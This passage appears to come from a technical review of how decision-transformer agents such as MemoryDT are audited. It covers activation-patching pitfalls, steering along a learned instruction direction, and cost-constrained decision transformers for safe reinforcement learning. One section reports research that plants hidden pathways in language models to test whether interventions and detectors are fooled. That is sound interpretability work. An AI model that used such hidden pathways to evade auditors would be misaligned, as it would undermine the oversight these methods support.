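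Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that only the latest return-to-go is needed. Each value is the previous one minus the reward just received, so the earlier values add only information about past rewards. In the standard model of a partly observed environment, past observations and actions already provide everything the agent can know about its current situation, so the past rewards add nothing. In MemoryDT those rewards are all 0, so every earlier return-to-go equals the latest one.

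To test the idea, Wang and colleagues removed the returns-to-go from the input sequence and used only the latest one to rescale and shift the transformer's output vector before the action prediction. This improved scores by about 10% on average across nine simulated-robot datasets. Scores rose from 42.5 to 43.0 on one dataset and from 68.3 to 99.4 on another. They also masked all the earlier returns-to-go in the original design. Its scores stayed within 1.5 points of the ordinary decision transformer's, so the earlier values contributed little. On the puzzle game 2048, which has a sparse reward like MemoryDT's, all three designs scored 0.93.

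Wang and colleagues accept two exceptions. Past rewards may reveal something about the environment that the observations do not, or they may help the network learn to distinguish situations that look alike. Their argument also concerns what a model needs, but a trained model can use a redundant copy that it doesn't need if the copy was always there during training. The auditor of an ordinary decision transformer therefore still has to change every copy.

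A decoupled model would be easier to audit in this respect because the requested return enters at one known place. The transformer layers never receive it, so any interaction between the return and the remembered object must occur after them. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) also moves the return-to-go out of the token sequence. It notes that requesting too high or too low a return impairs performance, which is a reason to take the two values for a patching experiment from returns in the training data.

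### The choice of runs and metric

Bloom's clean run is an awkward reference because neither turn was clearly more likely in it. Even a patch that restored the whole gap would only bring the model back to that state. The score of 0.87 corresponds to a logit difference of about −0.72, at which the model is still twice as likely to turn right as left. A better pair for studying the requested return would have a ball as the instruction and the ball on the right. The set routine then goes right when the requested return is 0.9 and left when it is 0, so a successful patch would reverse the direction of the turn.

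The metric can also miss part of the effect, because the left-right difference leaves out five of the model's seven actions, some of which gain probability at a requested return of 0. Probabilities would include those actions, but Heimersheim and Nanda explain that they exaggerate changes near a threshold because they depend exponentially on the logits. Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), compared the two metrics by patching MLPs in a language model recalling facts. The relative effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference with one way of corrupting the prompt, and 1.74 and 0.77 with random noise. For MemoryDT, an auditor could record all seven logits and then let the patched agent finish the episode, to see whether it was looking back or walking to the wrong object.

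The two directions of patching can also disagree, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that they differ by an interaction term, which depends on how much a component's effect changes with the state of the rest of the model. If $Y$ is the logit difference and the arrow shows which activation goes into which run, then

$$I = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupt} \leftarrow \text{clean}} - Y_{\text{clean} \leftarrow \text{corrupt}} + Y_{\text{corrupt}}$$

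Suppose the clean run has a logit difference of +2 and the corrupt run −3, and that two heads carry the same signal, with either head alone enough to produce the clean result. Copying one head's clean output into the corrupt run raises the difference to +2, an effect of 5. Copying its corrupt output into the clean run leaves the difference at +2, an effect of 0. The interaction is the second effect minus the first, 0 − 5 = −5. If both heads were necessary, the two effects would swap and the interaction would be +5. An auditor who patches in both directions can use this term to tell whether a component has a backup or needs another component to work.

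Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is limited by how far the change of input moves the activations. In the small language model GPT-2, they compared the rankings of attention heads produced by patching in each direction. The rank correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, but about 0.51 on two tasks with less similar prompts. In a larger version of GPT-2, it fell as low as 0.15. Changing MemoryDT's instruction alters one object in one observation, whereas changing the requested return alters nine tokens, so this problem is more likely to affect the second experiment. Bloom's scores measure how far clean activations restore the clean behaviour, and he reports no test in the other direction.

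### Off-distribution activations

Patching, like zero ablation, can take a model off-distribution. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle of radius $r$ that contains all natural activations. A patch that combines the horizontal coordinate of an activation at the far right with the vertical coordinate of one at the top produces a point about $1.41r$ from the centre, well outside the circle. They found that all three of the common methods they tested on language models also produced off-distribution activations.

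Some departures are harmless because moving the activation in that direction does not affect later layers. Others activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs. The patch may then produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use, and the experimenter would mistake that mechanism for the usual one.

One apparent remedy is to measure how unusual the patched activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the average activation adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It flags an activation if this distance is more than 2, and marks the flag as serious if the patch also produces at least 10% of the original difference between the runs.

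In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested such distances on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, in which they had planted hidden pathways. Each pathway was inactive on every benchmark prompt but could push the model towards an answer when an intervention moved the model's activations outside their normal range. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

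Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad intervention above a good one, so guessing gives 0.5. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about pronouns, which is worse than guessing. The bad interventions were often closer to natural activations than the good ones. The Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82 across models and tasks.

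A test of the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A stricter version improved most of these results but still failed on one model.

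Copying complete activations from real runs was the safest method tested. In the unmodified models, none of the successful full patches relied mainly on neurons outside their normal ranges. The same check detected 80% to 94% of the planted cases that affected individual neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations, so full patches could still have undetected problems involving unusual combinations.

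In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by a process with four known hidden states, then swapped activations between real runs. When the visible symbols gave clear evidence of the hidden state, swaps between different states changed the output much more than swaps within a state. The difference nearly disappeared when the evidence was weak. An auditor of MemoryDT could use a similar control by patching in an observation from another run with the same instruction. If that changed the action as much as a patch from a run with the other instruction, the patch would not be transferring the instruction.

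An activation patched into a decision transformer has to fit the rest of the context, even if it comes from a real run. For example, an activation from a run with a return-to-go of 0.9 may be unnatural beside eight return-to-go tokens set to 0. The auditor should either patch all the affected positions together or patch the last observation token after the model has gathered the information there.

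### Components that compensate

Other components can partly compensate for an ablation, as in Oskin's experiment. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They also found late MLPs that reduced the score of the most likely token, and reduced it less when the signal for that token was weaker. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in several models, but it was imperfect and varied between heads.

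Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts do not switch on in response to damage. On their account these parts oppose the signal all the time, and removing the signal also removes what they were opposing. To test this, they varied the signal gradually while four language models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a dose $\lambda$, where +1 is their normal value, −1 is their value on the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. They then measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later part $r$:

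$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the contribution at the halfway point. A part with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the verdict more strongly when the signal is stronger. Of the 81 later parts examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses with a median error of 9% of each part's range. A part that switched on only after damage would have produced a bend instead of a line.

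The evidence covers one main task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the parts because their weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood. The lines also stopped fitting when the researchers pushed the signal past −1. Still, the method is easy to apply to patching. An auditor can move an activation from its corrupt value towards its clean one in steps and measure the logits at each step. This shows whether the effect is gradual, which a single full patch can't show because it gives only the end point.

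Backups are another reason to patch several components at once. GPT-2's best-known circuit, which identifies the indirect object of a sentence, contains backup heads, but researchers saw their importance only after knocking out the heads they back up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that these backups have negative interaction terms, so testing a head in both directions can help reveal them without trying every combination. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with those from a corrupted prompt, the model's preference for the right answer fell by less than when they replaced only the 26 heads in the circuit. Some of the other heads must therefore have been reducing that preference.

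If an auditor finds that one head in a decision transformer drives an unwanted action, a developer might try to fix the model by deleting that head. The developer should then repeat the search on the edited model, because another component may still produce the action.

### Patches on part of an activation

Researchers often patch a subspace, meaning one or more directions within an activation, because they want to isolate a single piece of information. Makelov and colleagues, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), showed that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Their example is a tiny network with three hidden units:

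- $h_1$ copies the input but has no connection to the output.
- $h_2$ has a connection to the output with weight 2 but is 0 for every input.
- $h_3$ copies the input and passes it to the output with weight 1.

Only $h_3$ carries the input's effect to the output. Suppose an experimenter patches along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. If the input changes by 1, $h_1$ changes by 1, and the patch splits this change into 0.5 on $h_1$ and 0.5 on $h_2$. The output then rises by 2 × 0.5 = 1, just as it would if the experimenter had patched $h_3$. This happens because the patch uses variation in $h_1$, which is disconnected from the output, to activate $h_2$, which is otherwise dormant.

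Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the part of the direction that the next weights ignore and patching along what remains. In the example, this leaves $h_2$, which never varies, so the effect disappears, which reveals the illusion. An effect that stays about the same is evidence against an illusion. They also suggest checking how much the remaining part varies between inputs, since a direction that hardly varies is unlikely to carry information the model normally uses. Other researchers dispute how often the problem arises in practice.

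The risk is higher when an algorithm searches for the direction. In the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained such a search on models with planted hidden pathways that affected individual neurons, and 81% to 100% of its successes used those pathways. On GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty helped little when they kept the search from using the genuine signal, since almost all the remaining successes still depended on planted pathways.

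Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a simpler check, comparing the learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if other parts move the output in the opposite direction. In a small language model judging film reviews, a learned direction in the last activation moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess came from a training objective that kept rewarding larger effects, and disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of patching the whole activation.

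Bloom's two experiments did not patch learned directions, so this problem does not affect them. It would affect a claim that a single direction in MemoryDT's residual stream represents the instruction. Changing the whole instruction moved the logit difference by 8.2. If patching a learned direction moved it by 12 on the same pair of runs, the auditor should check how the rest of the activation affected the logit difference before treating the direction as the model's record of the key or the ball.

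## Steering MemoryDT along its instruction direction

Bloom's patching experiment showed where MemoryDT moves the information about its instruction, but not how its activations represent that information. In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) found a direction in the observation tokens that separates a key from a ball. They used it to predict which extra objects would make the model act as if it had seen the other instruction. Adding these objects and moving the tokens along the direction both shifted the model's preference between left and right, though some effects differed from what they had expected.

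### An observation as a sum of vectors

MemoryDT's one-hot coding gives each of the 7 × 7 squares in view 20 inputs. That makes 980 inputs, such as "key at (2,6)" or "green at (2,6)". The model learns a 256-dimensional vector for each of them, and the observation token is the sum of the vectors for whatever is present:

$$O_t = \sum_{i,j,c} I_t(i,j,c)\, f_{i,j,c}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the column and row of a square, $c$ is one of its 20 inputs and $f_{i,j,c}$ is the learned vector. The indicator $I_t$ is 1 if the input is present at timestep $t$ and 0 otherwise. Adding an object to an observation therefore adds a vector to the start of the residual stream, as activation steering does.

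The agent always sees itself at (3,6), in the middle of the bottom row. At the start of an episode, the instruction is on its left, at (2,6), and the two target objects are four rows ahead, at (1,2) and (5,2). The instruction can appear elsewhere in view as the agent moves. It is at (4,2) if the agent walks forward four steps and turns round, and at (0,5) if the agent walks forward three steps and turns left.

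The model receives a key at (2,6) and a key at (4,2) as separate inputs. Nothing in its design links them, so it has to learn that they mean the same thing.

The first observation contains both the instruction and the targets, but no single direction in the sum can give the correct turn. Suppose a direction gave each input a score, with a positive total meaning "left". The total would have to be positive when the instructed object is on the left (key instruction with key on the left, or ball instruction with ball on the left) and negative when the other object is on the left. Together, the two positive cases contain the same inputs as the two negative cases, so both pairs must have the same combined total, which can't be both positive and negative. Later layers therefore have to combine the instruction with the layout, so it makes sense to look for the instruction as a separate quantity in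 the token.

### Finding the direction

Bloom and Bailey first compared the learned vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. The vectors for a key and a ball at the same position tended to point in opposite directions. A clustering algorithm also grouped keys at (0,5), (2,6) and (4,2), all positions where the agent might see the instruction.

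They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to a small group of these vectors. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The instruction direction is the first component, which separated keys from balls regardless of position.

Bloom and Bailey report that the first two components explain 85.12% of the variance among keys and balls at four positions, which would be eight vectors. Elsewhere, they report that the first component alone explains 60% of the variance among "the 6 vectors included". The figures may come from different sets of vectors, so subtracting one from the other would not reliably give the second component's share.

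Both shares would be more impressive if they came from hundreds of vectors. PCA subtracts the vectors' average, so eight vectors vary in at most seven dimensions and six vectors in at most five. If the vectors were equally long and unrelated, each component would explain about a seventh of the variance for eight vectors and about a fifth for six. A share of 60% is still well above both.

To see where else the direction appeared, Bloom and Bailey took its dot product with the vectors for keys and balls at every position. The values were sizeable at many positions where the agent might see the instruction, usually with opposite signs for the two objects. The second component was harder to interpret. It seemed to distinguish between the view from the start and the view when looking back, but with opposite signs for keys and balls. It also appeared in objects at (3,4), which did not fit that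 interpretation. PCA may have failed to find a meaningful second direction because its directions must be perpendicular.

PCA uses only the learned vectors and never runs the model, so the instruction direction does not come from the kind of search that Tanyel and Ayvaz found could inflate a direction's effect. However, the researchers chose those vectors because they already suspected an instruction feature.

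### Predicting which objects would change the action

If the model adds up evidence for "key" and "ball" along one direction, enough ball vectors should outweigh a real key. Suppose, for illustration, that a key contributes +1 and a ball −1 at every position. With a key instruction, the total is +1. Adding one ball vector brings it to 0, and adding a second brings it to −1, the same total as replacing the key with a ball.

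Bloom and Bailey predicted this pattern and tested it with decoys, which are extra objects of the opposite kind to the instruction. They placed the decoys at (0,5) and (4,2), where the direction was strong. (The post also gives the second position as (2,4), but (4,2) must be correct because the instruction appears there when the agent looks back.) They edited only the first observation in a recorded sequence where the agent had walked forward four times and now had to turn left or right. The eight scenarios combined two instructions, two target layouts and two requested returns, 0 and 0.892. The highest reward an optimal policy could get was 0.892.

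Bloom and Bailey scored each edit by how much of the logit difference between left and right it restored. The original observation scores 0, and actually swapping the instruction scores 1. They call the original run "clean" and the swapped run "corrupt", which reverses the convention that a clean run scores 1.

| First observation | Expected score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 by definition | 0 |
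| Instruction swapped | 1 by definition | 1 |
| One decoy | About 0.5 | Roughly half in about half the cases, negligible in some others |
| Two decoys | About 1 | Mostly 0.80 to 0.90, at best 0.92 |

The two decoys worked nearly as well as a real swap, even though the model had never seen such observations in training. The researchers used the direction to choose these inputs and predict their effect, which is stronger evidence than finding a direction and then describing what it seems to do. They do not report trying other pairs of positions, so it is unclear how often the prediction would hold across the grid.

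Bloom and Bailey measured how far each edit moved the observation token along the instruction direction. Two decoys moved it less than a real swap did, which explains part of the shortfall. In the invented example, if each ball at a decoy position contributed −0.9 instead of −1, two of them would bring the total from +1 to −0.8, which is 90% of the way to −1.

The single-decoy results are harder to reconcile with the explanation. With a ball as the instruction, a ball-key target layout and a requested return of 0, a key at (0,5) achieved 0.43 of the effect, while a key at (4,2) achieved 0.03. Their sum is only about half the usual effect of a pair of decoys. The vectors add exactly in the observation token, so the departure from simple addition must arise later. Layer normalisation could cause some of it, because its rescaling depends on the whole token. The model may also respond only once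 the total passes a threshold, so that a small difference between two decoys could produce a large difference in their effects. Or the key vectors at the two positions may differ in some other way that affects the action.

A real swap at (2,6) always changes the token by the same vector, the ball vector minus the key vector for that position. An auditor who tested only such swaps could not tell whether the model had a general direction for the instruction or was responding to that particular difference. The decoys use vectors from other positions, so a successful prediction suggests that the model treats objects seen from different places as the same kind of evidence.

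The decoys don't show that someone could fool the agent by placing objects in the room. Bloom and Bailey added only the object vectors, without the colour inputs that accompany real objects. The square at (4,2) in the first observation is also between the place where the agent decides and the target on the right. A real object there would be in the agent's way if it turned right, and would appear in later observations.

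### Moving the token along the direction

Adding an object changes everything its vector contains. To test the instruction direction on its own, Bloom and Bailey intervened on it directly in the same eight scenarios. For a direction $v$ of length 1, an intervention that sets the token's value along $v$ to $c$ has the form

$$O' = O + (c - v \cdot O)\,v$$

Setting the token's component along the instruction direction to a chosen value leaves every perpendicular part of the token unchanged. This is activation steering in which the amount added depends on the token's starting value. Adding a fixed amount would instead bring tokens with different starting values to different final values. Bloom and Bailey suggest this may be why steering language models requires tuning the strength. They also compare their weak single decoys with the finding that adding one activation steers a language model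 less well than adding the difference between two, since in both cases the addition has to overcome what the original input already contains.

Varying $c$ changes the strength of the intervention gradually, like the stepwise changes that Ahmad and colleagues made to language-model neurons. Bloom and Bailey plotted the logit difference against the token's value along the direction. The plot was roughly linear in some scenarios, such as one with a key instruction, a key-ball layout and a requested return of 0, and S-shaped in others, such as one with a ball instruction, a ball-key layout and a requested return of 0.892. They take this as a sign that the model may use different mechanisms in different scenarios.

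The curves from the direct intervention closely resembled the pattern from the decoys. Bloom and Bailey conclude that the instruction direction "entirely explains" the decoys' effects, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that moving along the direction is enough to produce similar effects. To test whether the decoys work only through this direction, an auditor could add them while holding the token's value along $v$ fixed. If the left-right preference still changed, some other part of the decoys' vectors would be responsible.

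The direction $v$ lies in the residual stream. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* argues that patches along a direction there are less prone to the illusion of the disconnected and dormant units than patches inside an MLP. An MLP's hidden layer has many directions that its output weights ignore, and these create the illusion. Moving a token along $v$ can still take it off-distribution. Giving a key's token a ball's value along $v$ leaves the rest of its vector unchanged, so the token holds a combination of values that never occurred in training.

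Bloom and Bailey had two useful controls in the original and swapped observations, but they don't report a third, moving the token just as far in a random direction. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows why this control is worth having. The experimenters could predict how decisive an agent's choice would be from its activations, with a rank correlation of 0.771. But adding a steering direction associated with an action changed the agent's choice to that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing the whole activation over 12 tokens produced the intended action in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

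The instruction direction has much better support, because its effects had the predicted sign in most scenarios and resembled those of the decoys. Steering along a random direction would still show how much of the change comes from disturbing the token at all. An auditor could also place decoys at positions where the direction is weak. These decoys should have little effect if the explanation is right.

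Bloom and Bailey also didn't test removing the instruction without replacing it. Doing so could give a different result, since *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) found that activating a feature was more effective than removing one.

### When the action did not flip

Reversing the sign of the instruction direction usually reversed the model's preference between left and right, but not when the targets were in the key-ball layout and the requested return was 0.892. Bloom and Bailey left the explanation for later work.

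*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* offers a likely explanation. If "key-ball" lists the left object first, this is the layout in which the model looks back when the instruction is a key. In Bloom's patching results for that layout, with the return-to-go labels corrected, the model strongly prefers right when the instruction is a ball and has almost no preference when it is a key. Actually replacing the ball with a key would therefore remove most of the preference for right without making the model favour left.

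On this reading, the preferred action did not flip because of MemoryDT's own policy, and the intervention still did roughly what a real change of instruction would have done. An auditor who counted only changes in the preferred action would record a failure and miss the large effect on the logit difference. This is a good reason to compare a steered run with a real change of input rather than with the action the model ought to take.

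The direction also has no fixed relation to left or right. With the key on the left, moving the token towards "ball" should favour a right turn when the requested return is high, because the matching object is on the right. At a requested return of 0, it should favour a left turn, towards the wrong object. A developer who tested the direction only at high requested returns and then used it to keep the agent away from one side could send the agent there when the requested return is low.

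### The same decoys in a second model

Bloom and Bailey then tried the decoys on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant trained on the same recordings. Two decoys together usually came closer to the effect of a real swap than they had in MemoryDT, and sometimes exceeded that effect. Single decoys again had uneven effects.

The second model learned its own vectors, so the transfer suggests that the weakness comes from the task and the training data, not from chance in one training run. An auditor might therefore be able to find a test on a model whose activations are available and use it on a similar model whose activations are not. Bloom and Bailey did not find the transfer surprising, since the two models are so alike, and it is weak evidence about models with different data or designs.

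The scores above 1 mean that the decoys moved the model further than a real change of instruction did, perhaps because the decoys' combined value along the second model's own instruction direction was larger. These scores don't make the evidence stronger, just as they didn't for the learned directions that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, was unsure whether a toy model like MemoryDT was interesting for alignment. Bloom replied that MemoryDT has over a million parameters and resembles language models in its architecture and training. But he accepted that researchers know much less about the training data of larger models, and that direct interventions may not transfer easily to them if features overlap or occupy more than one direction. In MemoryDT, Bloom and Bailey knew every possible input and every place where the instruction might appear, which made it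 much easier to choose the vectors for PCA and the positions for the decoys.

### What happens over a whole episode

All the reported effects are changes in the agent's preference between left and right at one moment. The agent's first four moves were fixed, and Bloom and Bailey report no rollouts of a steered agent to the end of the episode. They also leave out the model's five other actions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a safety-relevant intervention must be specific as well as effective, and the left-right difference alone can't show whether this intervention is specific.

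On the usual route, a single turn nearly determines which object the agent reaches, because MemoryDT almost always walks forward after turning. A strong shift at the decision square would therefore probably send the agent to the other object. The outcome is harder to predict when the agent looks back at the instruction. For example, if the real instruction is a ball, the key is on the left and the requested return is high, an auditor might edit the first observation to indicate a key. The model may then no longer clearly favour either turn, and the agent may turn right twice and see the real ball at (4,2). The context would then contain an edited observation indicating a key and a new one indicating a ball. Which object the agent goes to might depend on whether the auditor also steers the later observations, and only a rollout would show the result.

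## Steering through the requested return and a cost limit

A decision transformer already has a control, the requested return, and changing it is a form of activation steering. In Bloom's one-layer Dynamic Obstacles model, the return-to-go token's starting vector is a linear function of the requested return, so raising the request from $R$ to $R'$ adds $(R' - R)\,w$ to it, where $w$ is a vector learned in training. Training exposed the model to $w$ at many strengths, which isn't true of a steering vector that a researcher computes afterwards. A developer who proposes a steering vector as a safety fix should show that it does something that changing the requested return would not.

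### Sweeping the requested return

To find out what the control does, an auditor can run a sweep, with many rollouts from the same starting positions at each of a range of requested returns, and plot the average return obtained against the return requested. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. It helps to add a histogram of the returns in the training data, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba did in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), because a request that falls in a gap is off-distribution.

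Joseph Bloom's sweep of the Dynamic Obstacles model produced an S-shaped curve that met the diagonal at −1, at 0 and near 1. He argued that the values between −1 and 0 should hardly count, because the model never received them in training. No single episode can return −0.5, so the model could average −0.5 only through a mix of outcomes, such as colliding in half the episodes and surviving in the other half. A point on the diagonal in that range would therefore not be a good sign.

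Low positive requests are also hard to meet because the agent has to delay reaching the goal. Under the task's reward formula, it earns a return of 0.5 by arriving after about 56% of the allowed steps, and until then balls move at random in its way. Bloom also had little training data with low positive returns. If the agent arrives early without hitting anything, it misses the requested return but does no harm, so an auditor should count collisions, timeouts and arrivals separately.

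MemoryDT's behaviour in Bloom's tests fitted the requested return, both when it was high and when it was 0. But a calibration plot doesn't distinguish an agent that walks to the wrong object from one that wanders until time runs out, so the auditor has to record where the agent went.

An imitator makes a useful control because it has no return input. *Decision Transformer Pocket*, a small published model, learned from 4,000 recordings in a corridor where a nearby reward is worth 0.4 and a treasure behind a locked door is worth more. Its developer reports that it took the nearby reward in all 300 episodes with a request of 0.4, and the treasure in all 300 with a request of 1.0. An imitator trained on the same observations and actions reached the requested outcome in 33.3% and 66.7% of episodes, respectively. These shares add up to 100%, as they would if the imitator ignored the request and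 always did the same thing from each of the three starting positions.

### A safety budget as a second input

A single return can hide harm, because a fast driver who clips the kerb may still outscore a careful one. Safe reinforcement learning often gives each step a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$, and looks for the policy with the highest average return within a cost budget $\kappa$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le \kappa$$

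The budget limits the average cost per episode, so a policy with a budget of 10 can satisfy it with a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 100 in the tenth.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added a cost limit to the decision transformer's input. Each timestep gets a fourth token, the cost-to-go, which is the cost still to come in the recording. At run time the user also requests a total cost, and the program subtracts each cost from that total as it occurs. Costs are never negative, so no recording contains a negative cost-to-go. An agent that exceeds the requested total gets one, which puts the model off-distribution just after something has gone wrong. The method also needs immediate cost measurements during deployment, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation.

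A decision transformer whose only change was the added token exceeded a cost budget of 10 on all five simulated-robot tasks. Its cost averaged 4.42 times the budget and was 11.83 times the budget on one task. One difficulty is that a user may request a combination of high return and low cost that appears in no recording, so the model has to compromise between the two.

Liu and colleagues trained the model to put the cost limit ahead of the requested return. Suppose the request is a return of 100 with a cost limit of 10, and the best recording within that limit has a return of 60 and a cost of 8. They add a copy of this recording to the training data, with every return-to-go raised by 40 and every cost-to-go raised by 2. The model then learns to respond to the impossible request with the best safe behaviour in the data. They also had the model output a distribution over actions instead of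 a single action.

With these changes, the constrained decision transformer stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks, averaging 0.72 times the limit. Without the relabelled copies, it exceeded the limit on all five, averaging 1.54 times the limit. An imitator trained only on safe recordings had a lower cost, at 0.39 times the limit, but its reward score was 71, compared with 83 for the constrained model.

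A model that takes both a return request and a cost request should be tested across a range of each. When Liu and colleagues fixed the cost request and raised the return request, the cost incurred by the version without relabelling rose steadily until it exceeded the limit, while the full version stayed within it. An auditor who tested only modest return requests would have passed both versions.

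Good calibration on these tasks did not carry over to all others. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) plotted requested against obtained cost for constrained decision transformers on several tasks. Some policies exceeded the requested cost, some were far too cautious, and some did one or the other depending on the cost requested.

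### How often newer models exceed the budget

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the training loss, which treats the cost as a number to match when it should be a limit. Their model, RCDT, keeps both requests but changes the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{\tau} W_\tau \sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid \ldots)\; -\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}[Q]\; +\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]$$

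The weight $W_\tau$ is larger for recordings with a high return and a low cost. $Q$ and $C$ are learned estimates of the future reward and cost of the actions the model itself would choose. The coefficient $\lambda$ grows when the estimated cost is above a reference level and shrinks when it is below. Using $Q$ and $C$ brings back the learned value estimates that the original design avoided, along with their risk of error.

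Bai and colleagues tested RCDT on DSRL, a public benchmark for offline safe reinforcement learning. They used 34 tasks from two robot simulators and a driving simulator, with three budgets per task and five training seeds. The table counts the tasks on which the average cost exceeded the budget. BC-Safe imitates only safe recordings. TraC sorts recordings into desirable and undesirable ones and imitates the desirable ones.

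| Method | One model for all budgets | Tasks over budget, of 34 | Average return: SafetyGym, BulletSafetyGym, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | yes | 6 | 0.40, 0.52, 0.18 |
| TraC | no | 4 | 0.46, 0.61, 0.53 |
| Constrained decision transformer | yes | 11 | 0.55, 0.61, 0.40 |
| RCDT | yes | 5 | 0.59, 0.63, 0.69 |

RCDT earned more reward than the constrained decision transformer on all three suites and went over budget on fewer than half as many tasks. But on one circle-driving task, cost rose from 1.78 to 2.14 times the budget. The constrained decision transformer again stayed within budget on the five tasks that Liu and colleagues had used, so the two sets of results don't conflict, and the wider benchmark includes harder tasks.

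An operator would want to know the share of episodes that exceed the budget, which these counts do not give. Each score is an average over the three budgets and the seeds. A model whose cost is 1.8 times the strictest budget, 0.6 times the middle one and 0.5 times the loosest would score 0.97 and count as safe. RCDT scored 0.99 on three tasks. An auditor should report each budget separately, with the proportion of episodes over the limit and the worst episode.

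The training data also affect whether a request works. On one running task, the constrained decision transformer's cost was 0.04 times the limit after training on the full dataset. When Bai and colleagues removed the 40% of recordings with the highest returns, its cost was 1.64 times the limit, while RCDT's was 0.75 times. A sweep made before retraining may therefore be a poor guide to how the retrained model behaves, even if the architecture and requests stay the same.

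Bai and colleagues also give a theorem about how closely obtained costs follow requested ones. As stated, it puts an upper limit on the requested cost minus the obtained cost, which limits how far the obtained cost can fall below the requested one. If the obtained cost is higher than requested, the difference is negative and the inequality holds however large the excess is, so an auditor can't cite the theorem as a safety guarantee.

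### High returns that came from luck

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The risky action returns +10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, so its average return is −8. The safe action always returns +1. Both actions appear equally often in the recordings.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to work out what a return-conditioned model learns from unlimited data. If $\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $g$ the requested return, the model chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

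$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

When the requested return is 10, the risky action has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. The model always gambles because every recording that returned 10 was a gamble that paid off. The training data also includes the lost gambles, but they are labelled with a return of −10.

| Requested return | Action chosen | Average return obtained |
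|---|---|---|
| 10 | Risky | −8 |
| 1 | Safe | 1 |
| −10 | Risky | −8 |

Requesting the highest return in the data, as is usually advised, gives the worst available result here. A sweep would expose the problem quickly, because 90% of the episodes at a request of 10 would end in a loss. It would be much less reliable at detecting rare harm. If an agent crashes once in 1,000 episodes, 100 rollouts will show no crash about 90% of the time.

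According to Paster and colleagues, a model can reliably achieve a request only if conditioning on it doesn't change the odds of what the environment does next. In the example, the risky action wins 10% of the time overall but 100% among recordings that returned 10, so a model trained on those recordings learns to act as if winning were certain.

They tested this with decision transformers on three tasks. In a gambling task where a safe action always gave a reward of 1, the best average they obtained by varying the requested return was −0.02. In a version of 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the model won about 60% of games at best, and training on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them did not help. The third task was Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes failed to block one column. The decision transformer's best average there is 0.2 in the paper's text but 0.8 in its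 results table, so the size of that effect is unclear.

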